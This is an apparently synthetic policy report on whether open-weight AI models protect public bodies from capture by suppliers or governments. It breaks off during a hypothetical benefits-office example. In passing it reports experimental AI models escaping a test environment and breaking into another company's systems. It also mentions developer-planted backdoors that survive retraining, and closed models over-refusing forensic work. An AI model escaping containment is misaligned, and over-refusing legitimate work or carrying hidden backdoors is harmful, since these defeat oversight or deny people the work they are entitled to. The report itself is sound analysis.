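# Open Weights as a Safeguard Against Capture of AI Used by Public Institutions

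## Open weights and the ways a public body can obtain AI

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the software that runs them, they make up the model. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights and others can use the models only on the developers' terms.

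Ministries, courts, armies and regulators increasingly work with closed models, which the companies that own them can change, restrict or withdraw. This raises the worry of capture, in which an outside party or a faction gains lasting power to steer a public body's work through the AI it uses. Open weights are one proposed safeguard. The reasoning is that a ministry with its own copy of a model needs nobody's permission to keep using it. How well this holds depends a good deal on what the ministry gets when it downloads a model and on what a closed supplier could have offered instead.

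### From training to use

A benefits office, for example, might want a model to summarise each case file on one page that a caseworker can read before an interview. A file may run to a hundred pages of application forms, medical letters, payslips and notes of phone calls.

The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. The software turns the text of the file into numbers, passes them through the layers, multiplying by the weights at each one, and predicts the next word. It adds that word and repeats the process until the summary is complete. Running a model this way is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

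Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model guesses wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. No benefits office will do that, but training produces a set of files, which are easy to copy. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model.

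If the office finds the summaries competent but generic, it can collect a few thousand that its best caseworkers wrote and train the model a little further on those, so that payment dates come first and the office's own abbreviations are used correctly. This further training, called fine-tuning, costs far less than the original training. It works by changing the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can do it. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning through their online services, within limits they set.

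Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model: filters that check inputs and outputs, and staff who monitor use. An online service normally has both kinds. A downloaded model comes with the trained refusals, though fine-tuning can remove them, and whoever runs it decides whether to add filters. A supplier's filter might block a file at the benefits office that describes domestic violence or drug use. If the office runs its own copy, it can choose a filter that suits its work, but it also has to build and maintain that filter.

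### Five forms of supply

The simplest way to get the summaries is the developer's online service. The office's software sends each file over the internet to the developer's computers, which send back a summary. In a government cloud, a cloud company runs the same closed model in data centres reserved for public customers, usually inside the country and with vetted staff. A few developers, including Google with its Gemini models, license closed weights to run on the customer's own machines, where a contract, and often encryption, stops the customer from copying or examining them. The office can also self-host an open-weight model, which means downloading it and running it on computers the office controls. A fully open model works the same way, except that its developer has also published the training data, code and documentation.

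| Form of supply | Who can read the case files | Who can change the model | Who can stop it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's online service | The developer, within the contract | The developer, at any time | The developer | The developer; the office sees only outputs |
| Closed model in a government cloud | The cloud company, and the developer if the contract lets it | The developer; the office can sometimes hold on to a version for a while | The developer or the cloud company | The developer; the office sees only outputs |
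| Closed weights on the office's machines | The office alone, if the machines have no outside connection | The developer makes new versions; the office may choose when to install them | The developer, if the licence or its software key expires | The developer, and the office as far as the contract allows |
| Open-weight model, self-hosted | The office | The office | The office | Anyone, but the weights only |
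| Fully open model, self-hosted | The office | The office, which could also retrain it from the start | The office | Anyone, including the training data and code |

More control tends to mean a weaker model. Developers sell their most capable models only in the closed forms, and Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed them by somewhat less than a year. Fully open models are fewer and further behind. *Open source in the AI age* (2026), the notes of a European workshop on open source, lists Apertus and the Allen Institute's OLMo as examples and reports that people do not yet see such models as frontier models.

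The privacy gain from open weights comes from self-hosting. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for its Llama models confirms that the company cannot see what users put into a model they have downloaded, but that assurance does not cover whoever runs the computers. Muse Spark Open was available on its first day through seven companies that run it for customers, and an office that rents it from one of them sends its case files to a private firm, much as it would with a closed model. The workshop notes' rule that "you only use open stuff when you control it" still seems slightly too strict, because an office that dislikes its host can take the same open model to another. UNDP's *Open Models, Digital Sovereignty, and the Future of AI* (2026) points out that many firms can host an open model, while generally only its creator can host a proprietary one.

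A developer can replace the weights behind an online service overnight, and the change is easy to overlook. Two claimants with similar files may then get summaries from different models, one in March and one in June. An office with its own copy keeps the same weights until it decides to change them, but nobody else will repair them. Bengio and colleagues note that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that anyone will adopt an update.

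A developer that withdraws a model cannot recall weights the public already has. Meta, for example, no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its usual download route and points users to a later version, but an office that saved the older model can still run it.

### What counts as open source AI

People often call open-weight models "open source", and mostly they are wrong to. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under the Open Source Initiative's text, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it, changed or unchanged. Those freedoms mean little without the materials, so the developer must also release three things:

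- the parameters;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer may withhold data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records, but must still describe it in full.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports that volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM, Falcon and StarCoder2 would probably have passed with different licences. The organisation calls these results part of a learning process and does not certify models.

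A model can thus fall short of open source because of what its developer withholds or because of its licence, as two of Meta's 2026 releases show. The smaller Muse Glimmer came out under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence with no commercial restrictions. Meta kept back the training data and code, so the model still isn't open source AI, as OpenUK's chief executive Amanda Brock told a reporter (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). Muse Spark Open followed under Meta's own licence, with "limited commercial terms". Liesenfeld (2025) of the European Open Source AI Index complained that the French company Mistral had likewise published the weights of Mistral Large 3 but kept the data secret. An earlier survey of 45 generative systems by Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, described by DataEthics.eu, found that the term "open source" was widely used for models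 that were open-weight at best.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites competitive advantage and privacy as reasons developers withhold data. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) adds that much training data has unclear copyright status, which makes sharing it risky.

Some critics think the 2024 definition is too lenient. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls it terrible in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*. He argues that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's own forum made the same case in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*. The contributor could rebuild the database program PostgreSQL at once from its source code if every working copy vanished, but nobody outside Meta could rebuild Llama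 if every copy of its weights did. The organisation answers that practitioners who want to modify a trained model don't necessarily go back to its data, and that requiring full publication would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields like medicine.

Both sides have a point, depending on what the benefits office wants to do. The office needs the weights and some fine-tuning software to adapt the summaries to its own forms. It would want the training data to find out why the model understates a certain kind of illness, or to rebuild the model without that fault.

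The definition has not settled how people use the term. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that it failed to gain support and favours measuring openness component by component. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted four non-binding labels. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires every component to be shared, including the full training data. "Open Source AI" allows gaps in the data only where sharing is legally or technically impossible. "Open Weights" means that the weights and the code to run them are under an open source licence, while "Weights Available" means that they are under a licence with restrictions. In everyday speech, "open-weight" covers both of the last two.

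The label also has legal value, because the EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties under certain conditions. Yet according to TNO's *Open and European language models* (2026), a study of what the Dutch government should look for, providers largely decide how to classify their own models. TNO calls the result open washing, in which a developer advertises the open parts and withholds information that scientists or lawyers would need.

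### What a licence can still forbid

An open source licence cannot rule out particular uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) traces this to the Open Source Initiative's rule against discriminating between fields of activity. Developers who want to restrict how people use their models therefore write their own licences, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds that leading releases still rely on such licences.

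Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, for example, makes compliance with a separate use policy a condition of the licence and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. A benefits office will not reach that threshold, but the use policy might affect it. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure, and Meta's example of the latter is a company that manages Burlington's electricity grid. Meta defines critical infrastructure as whatever governments consider essential to the functioning of society and the economy. The United States counts government services among its critical sectors, so a system that pays out benefits could arguably fall under the ban. An agency in doubt can email Meta, which considers requests case by case.

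The policy also denies individuals and companies based in the European Union rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It is unclear whether a Dutch ministry falls into either group.

These licence terms are hard to enforce against someone who already has the files, as *Beyond the Binary* notes. They may also be legally weak. Copyright requires a human author, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* considers weights unlikely to qualify, though no court has settled the matter. If weights can't be copyrighted, a licence probably binds only as a contract between the developer and whoever accepted it. But a public body can't plan its services around terms it expects to break, so a restrictive licence brings back part of the dependence that downloading the weights was supposed to end. *If open source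 is to win, it must go public* also points out that a company like Meta can tighten its future licences, or stop releasing models, whenever it likes.

### The free-software precedent

Governments have already had this argument about ordinary software. The free-software movement, which began in the 1980s, held that users should be free to run, study, change and share their programs, and the Open Source Initiative based its four freedoms for AI on the movement's definition of free software. In 2002 the Peruvian congressman Edgar Villanueva defended a bill that would have required free software across the state administration. He argued, in reply to objections from Microsoft, that the upkeep of software that handles public data should not depend on the goodwill of suppliers. The right to leave a supplier did not make leaving easy for Munich, whose city council decided in 2003 to move its computers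 from Windows to Linux and voted in 2017 to go back.

Also in 2017, the Free Software Foundation Europe launched the "Public Money? Public Code!" campaign, which demanded that governments publish the software they pay for. The cause has since reached official policy in the Open Source Strategy, which the European Commission published in June 2026 as part of a package on technological sovereignty (Muto 2026, *The EU Open Source Policy*).

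The precedent carries over to AI only in part, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. Suppose the benefits office also runs a conventional program that decides who is eligible. An auditor can open the code, find the line that sets the income limit and check it against the law. The summarising model has no line that determines whether it mentions a medical letter, because that behaviour is spread across billions of numbers that no person wrote. The Open Source Initiative says that people wrote the core of Linux, can read it and can reliably rebuild it from source, while even the creators of a large model struggle to repeat its training.

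A public office can alter an open-weight model with an afternoon's fine-tuning, but it can't learn what any one part of the model does by looking at the weights. An auditor has to run experiments on the model to find out how it treats a file. This is closer to the opposite of UNDP's analogy, which compares an open-weight model to a car whose engine the customer may look at but not alter.

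## What capture means, and the argument for open weights

A supplier, a foreign government or a minister's inner circle captures a public body's AI by gaining lasting power to steer the body's work through it, even if they never use that power. For example, a benefits office is exposed if its supplier could quietly change what the case summaries leave out, whether or not the supplier ever does. Almost anyone who sells to a government has some influence over it, so the definition needs a threshold. A supplier has only influence if the office could notice the steering and get out of it, by refusing a change or moving to another model, before its work suffered.

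*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on how American administrative law should adapt to AI, describes a similar idea called infrastructural capture, in which vendors who build and control the systems agencies use to deal with the public could gain leverage over those agencies. This report's definition is wider because it also covers people inside the government.

### Four channels

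The simplest way to use such power is to withdraw the model. If the supplier stops the service, or a government orders it to, the caseworkers go back to reading hundred-page files. The threat alone may be enough, because an office that fears losing its summaries has a reason to please the supplier.

A supplier can also leave the model running but restrict its uses, through written terms or filters that block certain requests. These restrictions can block uses that nobody meant to block. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection recounts in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) that leading closed models then refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards misclassified the forensic work as hacking. Hugging Face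 turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

The supplier can also change the model's behaviour unseen, by replacing the weights or editing the standing instructions sent with every request. The summaries might then begin to leave out, for example, the reasons claimants give for missing an appointment. No error message would appear, and a caseworker who reads only the summary would have nothing to compare it with.

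Finally, a supplier can exploit high switching costs. If moving to another model would take two years of testing and staff retraining, the supplier can attach conditions to renewal, such as dropping an outside audit. High switching costs also make the other channels much more effective, since an office that can quickly replace a model has little reason to give in to a threat to withdraw it.

### What capture is not

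Regulatory capture is an older idea and works differently. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it then works mainly for their benefit. An industry may want subsidies, barriers against new rivals, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. One of Stigler's examples is American states' limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

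Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. An anniversary essay in ProMarket praises the article but calls its most famous line, about industries acquiring regulation, an overstatement.

The railways Stigler described used politics to get a rule they wanted. A supplier can capture a court's AI without lobbying anyone or wanting any rule changed, and the court may have no authority over the supplier. Both kinds of capture could occur in an agency that inspects AI companies and drafts its inspection reports with one of those companies' models.

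Vendor lock-in is a matter of cost. A locked-in office may simply pay too much for good summaries year after year, which wastes public money. Lock-in becomes capture only when it gives the supplier lasting power over how the office treats claimants, whether or not the supplier ever uses that power.

Dependence on a supplier is more ordinary still. The office depends on its electricity company, which has no say in who gets a disability payment. Dependence on AI is unusual in that staff lose skills they no longer practise. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a study of public attitudes, warns that reliance on AI can erode an institution's expertise and make it hard to take the work back. This can happen without anyone steering anything, and open weights do nothing to prevent it, because caseworkers who have forgotten how to work through a full file depend on a downloaded model as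 much as a rented one.

A foreign state usually applies pressure through a supplier, who may dislike it as much as the customer does. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman showed that states at the hub of a global network can cut others off from it or watch what passes through it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, extend this to the few companies that supply the most capable AI. Two of these companies' models became unavailable worldwide in June 2026 after an American export order. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that such pressure is faster than ordinary supplier trouble and is selective, because a state can restore access to some countries and ask for concessions in return.

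A government that gives up a technology deal with China because a foreign state threatens to cut off its AI models has been coerced, but that alone doesn't give anyone control over its courts or benefits offices. It would be capture if the foreign state could keep using the threat to make a regulator treat that state's companies more leniently. A contract offers little protection in either case, because the supplier has to obey its own government.

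### Three hard cases

Suppose a supplier refuses, on ethical grounds, to let a police force use its model for mass surveillance. If the ban was in the contract from the start and the force could buy elsewhere, it is a condition of sale. The problem arises when the supplier can change its restrictions after the force has come to rely on the model. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, writes of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: "The risk is not the restriction. It is the discretion." By that standard, it does not matter whether the supplier's reasons are ethical.

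That definition seems right, but the public would not necessarily be better off without the refusal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states stay at least loosely tied to human interests because they depend on people, including the officials who staff them. As AI replaces those officials, a supplier that refuses a surveillance job provides a little of the check that a clerk used to provide by refusing an abusive order.

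In another case, a court uses a drafting tool to summarise witness statements, and after an update the tool writes that witnesses "failed to recall" things where it used to write that they "could not recall" them. Nobody planned the change, and the supplier may not know about it, but it could hurt a litigant just as much as a deliberate one. The supplier has captured the tool only if it can keep making such changes without the court noticing. A court is largely protected against this if it tests each new version on a fixed set of old cases and can stay on the previous version.

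*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would require a formal public process for any update that significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the groups concerned, and would have agencies log changes. Those duties make sense whoever holds the weights, because a court's own technicians can also change a model without telling the judges.

A minister could have the benefits office's public chatbot tuned to credit the ruling party with every increase and blame the opposition for every cut. The definition includes factions to cover cases like this, where no outside party is involved. An elected minister may tell the office to apply a new law strictly, in a published instruction that a court can review, but tuning a model in private escapes that review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes a milder version as propaganda risk, where an agency doesn't need to lie but can have its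 AI stress a proposal's benefits, play down its drawbacks and describe the alternatives uncharitably.

Open weights make this case worse. The minister needs only a few technicians to fine-tune the model, and no supplier can refuse permission. An older kind of propaganda would have needed many press officers and caseworkers to cooperate.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for open weights as a safeguard runs as follows:

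1. Public bodies give AI work that matters to their independence.
2. Whoever controls a model's weights can withdraw the model, restrict its uses, change its behaviour unseen and exploit the cost of switching.
3. Contracts and law do not restrain that power enough.
4. A public body that holds open weights is free of that power.
5. The gain in independence outweighs the misuse and security costs.

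Public bodies should therefore do such work on open-weight models that they hold themselves. This conclusion depends on all five premises, and each could be true of one public body but not another.

The AI's work would matter little if it were mostly clerical, or if officials reliably caught its mistakes. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of caseworkers the same files, with summaries from a different model for each group. If both groups reached the same decisions, it would hardly matter who controlled the model. The result would surely depend on the task, since a system that sorts the post has less influence than one that recommends refusing a disability claim.

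The second premise depends on the assumption that power comes with owning the weights, but there are exceptions in both directions. A developer that licenses closed weights to run on a ministry's own disconnected machines still owns the weights but can't reach them. A cloud company may have plenty of power over a customer without having any rights in the model. Grogan argues that a customer can replace its connection to a model in an afternoon. Leaving a cloud provider is much harder, because the customer has to move its data and undo years of integration, and rivals may lack the necessary security approvals. If public bodies can change models easily but remain stuck with their cloud provider, the premise is wrong about how hard it is to switch, and open weights would leave much of the lock-in in place.

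A record of public bodies enforcing their rights would refute the premise about contracts and law. It might include a court ordering a supplier to keep a model running, or an agency's audit catching an unannounced change. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* recommends audit rights, contracts that let an agency take its work elsewhere, and staff who can evaluate models themselves. But according to Woodward and Rogoyski, customers who lose a model to a government order usually have no contractual remedy. Large buyers may do better. Grogan reports that American officials are drafting procurement rules that would require suppliers to grant irrevocable rights for any lawful government use, though few small countries could demand the same.

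The fourth premise is the easiest to overstate. It fails if someone can still steer a public body that runs its own copy of a model. The developer may have planted a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which makes the case for fully open models, notes that retraining an open-weight model until it behaves well on tests doesn't prove that every backdoor is gone. The public body may also come to need the developer's next version. Self-hosting also gives the minister with the partisan chatbot more power over the model.

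A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. If a public body holds its own copy of the weights, the developer cannot withdraw or alter that copy and can restrict its use only through the licence. Holding the weights also makes it somewhat easier to switch suppliers, but it does not protect against whoever commands the public body.

A ministry that downloads a model already on the internet adds almost nothing to what a criminal can do with it, so the relevant costs are those of running and securing it. Misuse becomes a concern when governments encourage developers to release weights they would otherwise have kept private, by funding them or promising to buy. The question then is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. A serious attack that depended on one released model, and that no other available model could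 have supported, would count heavily against the report's premise. So would evidence that self-hosted models gave claimants worse service.

### Who argues for it

Grogan argues for open weights on national security grounds, because a government that holds the weights controls the model and no longer depends on a vendor's policies, finances or security-cleared staff. Grogan also thinks open models have caught up with closed ones, but later tests do not support this. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, by British and American government institutes. On 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. Grogan's argument does not require open models to match closed ones, though, because a task like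 summarising a case file probably does not need the best model.

Companies make a broader commercial case. The industry letter Microsoft published, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), says open weights give customers control over their data and protect them from lock-in, and it lists public institutions among those that could build on open models. It also acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. Kostanyan compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning, and cites an estimate that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' production use of language models over the internet.

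Most of these advocates have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which all signed the letter, make chips that run them, while Meta, Mistral and Reflection develop them. This interest may explain why the letter leaves out what a public body would have to spend on staff and security to run a model well, though it doesn't make the advocates wrong. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are closed, signed days after the letter was published. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic had been arguing the opposite in Washington in the same week.

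Advocates of public AI base their case on democracy. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities should treat AI as infrastructure, like streets and sewers, which public law governs because everyone shares the benefits and burdens. On this view, a city can't hand the important decisions about a system to a private firm, and the weights are only part of what the public should control. In *Openness in AI development* (2026), written for the digital-rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena presents openness as a path to long-term independence. Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, makes a similar but more practical argument in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026). Ukraine is building its national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma because, in his view, sovereignty means owning the layer where a country adapts a model to its needs.

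### Who doubts it

The critics doubt that open weights would end dependence on a handful of suppliers, or they think the drawbacks are too great. Few defend the dependence itself. The Tony Blair Institute favours open models but denies that they are a "silver bullet" for sovereignty. A country that adopts one may also take on the chips, cloud services and technical standards that come with it. Huawei, for example, markets the Chinese model DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa and other African countries.

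In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the Centre for Future Generations shares the worry that Europe would swap American suppliers for Chinese ones. It also worries about misuse, because users can easily strip out a released model's safeguards. The think tank would demand stronger evidence of safety before developers release more capable models. It wants governments to favour European open models where these bring clear benefits, but not to require openness where closed models are materially better.

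In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denies that the company ever sought a ban. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Amodei on how hard it is to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use, and reports that he wants mandatory safety tests for open and closed models alike. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp* that he also disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic has released no open-weight models, so its position suits its business, as Nvidia's does.

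*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access would only move the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It proposes instead building controls into the chips that run the models and requiring commercial distributors of open-weight models to share legal responsibility for foreseeable harms.

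## Loss of access: when a model is switched off

The second premise of the argument is that whoever controls a model's weights can, among other things, withdraw the model. Nobody seriously disputes that a developer can do this, but it is less clear whether anyone would do it to a public body, or how much harm it would cause. The best evidence so far comes from June 2026, when an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide.

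### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, three days earlier. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Washington time. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had to suspend access to the model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

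The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Earlier American controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*).

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the administration was more broadly worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere misusing such systems.

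Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. It repeated the exploit test on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same code. It argued that recalling models over such narrow flaws would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided they follow a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the flaw down, but if its tests are right, the order deprived customers of a useful model and did little to limit what attackers could do.

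The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that they included federal agencies. The administration did not say how it would vet the organisations.

The controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began (Global Trade Alert, *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department dropped its export licence requirement after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services,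 and the big cloud platforms were to follow.

Before service was restored, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also blocks harmless requests during routine programming more often than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### How allied governments reacted

Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained that the country had lost access to the most advanced AI in the world: "Not by us, but by a decision taken in another country." Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, reports that Narayan used the episode to argue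 for building AI in Britain. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit that week, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that they did not discuss the directive.

Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports other responses. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that Europe needed its own language models and open-weight models or would face "digital colonization". Changing suppliers is a different remedy from adopting open-weight models. A closed model from a British company would end the British government's dependence on Washington, but the company could still withdraw it.

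### Whose work stopped

It is hard to find a public body that the shutdown harmed. Tom's Hardware reports that government projects worldwide stopped, but names none. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said that hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model, without saying which.

The only agency that press reports name is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence against it. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites two anonymous sources who said that parts of the agency had lost Mythos 5, though they may have kept access to earlier versions. The order was meant to keep the model from foreigners, so the agency's loss looks like a side effect. A public body can evidently lose access to a model because of a dispute that doesn't involve it.

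Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban because security teams were using the models to find flaws before attackers did.

The damage to public services was small for several reasons. The models had been out for only three days, so few offices can have come to depend on them. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Customers could also switch to another supplier. During the shutdown, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) adds that OpenAI widened its partnerships with organisations in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and other allied countries at the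 same time.

But OpenAI is subject to the same government as Anthropic, and by the end of June it had limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at Washington's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, under the letter lifting the restrictions, the Commerce Department could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. That reserved power matters more to the question of capture than the 18 days.

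A clearer interruption came in September, when Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities before their release. The institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes September as the first time that Anthropic had left it out. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and that it reversed the order in October after lobbying by Narayan.

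Here a foreign government did stop a public body from doing part of its job. But open weights would not have helped, because the institute needed to examine that particular model, not a substitute.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The nearest precedent is a case outside AI, the American sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. He was the first target of an order President Trump signed in February 2025, which allowed sanctions on people involved in the court's investigations of the United States and its allies. American sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the people they name, and the court relied on Microsoft software.

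In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court during the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. AP's report and Microsoft's statement can both be true if Khan lost his account while the court kept its service, but they don't establish who decided to disconnect him.

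That October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open source package developed by a company the German government owns. Microsoft had meanwhile tried to reassure European customers by promising to sue if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, a pledge that RUSI quotes. But the court's officials would still have had no email while they waited for a ruling on such a lawsuit.

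The court's experience supports the premise in a way that the Fable 5 shutdown does not, because the US government chose its targets for their official work and meant the sanctions to hurt. The case also suggests that individual officials lose access before the whole institution does. The 2025 sanctions named officials, not the court itself, but a prosecutor without email can delay the work of many colleagues who still have it.

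### What survives a cut-off

An order to suspend access works on a closed model because the developer can stop answering requests. A downloaded model runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. If a benefits office had saved an open-weight model in May 2026 and its developer had received the same directive in June, the model would have continued to summarise case files as before.

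The office would lose some things around the model:

- **Updates.** The developer might no longer be able to supply a better version or a fix for a fault. A government can also stop the next release altogether, and China has drafted export controls that may restrict its own developers.
- **Support.** Engineers at the developer, or at an American contractor, might have to stop answering the office's questions. Its own staff would need to know how to repair the system.
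- **Rented computing.** If the office runs the model on an American company's machines, an order to that company can stop it. The office still has the files but must find somewhere else to run them, and suitable chips can be scarce.

The office also needs to be legally allowed to keep using the model. American export rules generally do not cover software that its developer has already published for anyone to download, so an order like June's would be hard to use against an open-weight model. Sanctions on a named institution could reach further, because an American technician who maintained the model for a sanctioned court would risk prosecution even if the court owned the machine.

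A model's licence can also lead to loss of access. Meta's Llama 4 licence, for example, requires users to comply with trade laws, so a sanctioned public body might breach it by continuing to use the model. The model would still run, but the body's own lawyers might have it switched off. The Apache 2.0 licence doesn't require compliance with trade laws.

### Eighteen days at a benefits office

In a hypothetical example, a European benefits office uses AI to summarise 300 case files a day, and each summary saves a caseworker 20 minutes. Without the summaries, the office needs 100 more hours of work a day. The directive arrives late on Friday evening in Europe, so staff discover the loss of access on Monday 15 June, with 12 working days left in the month, including that Monday.

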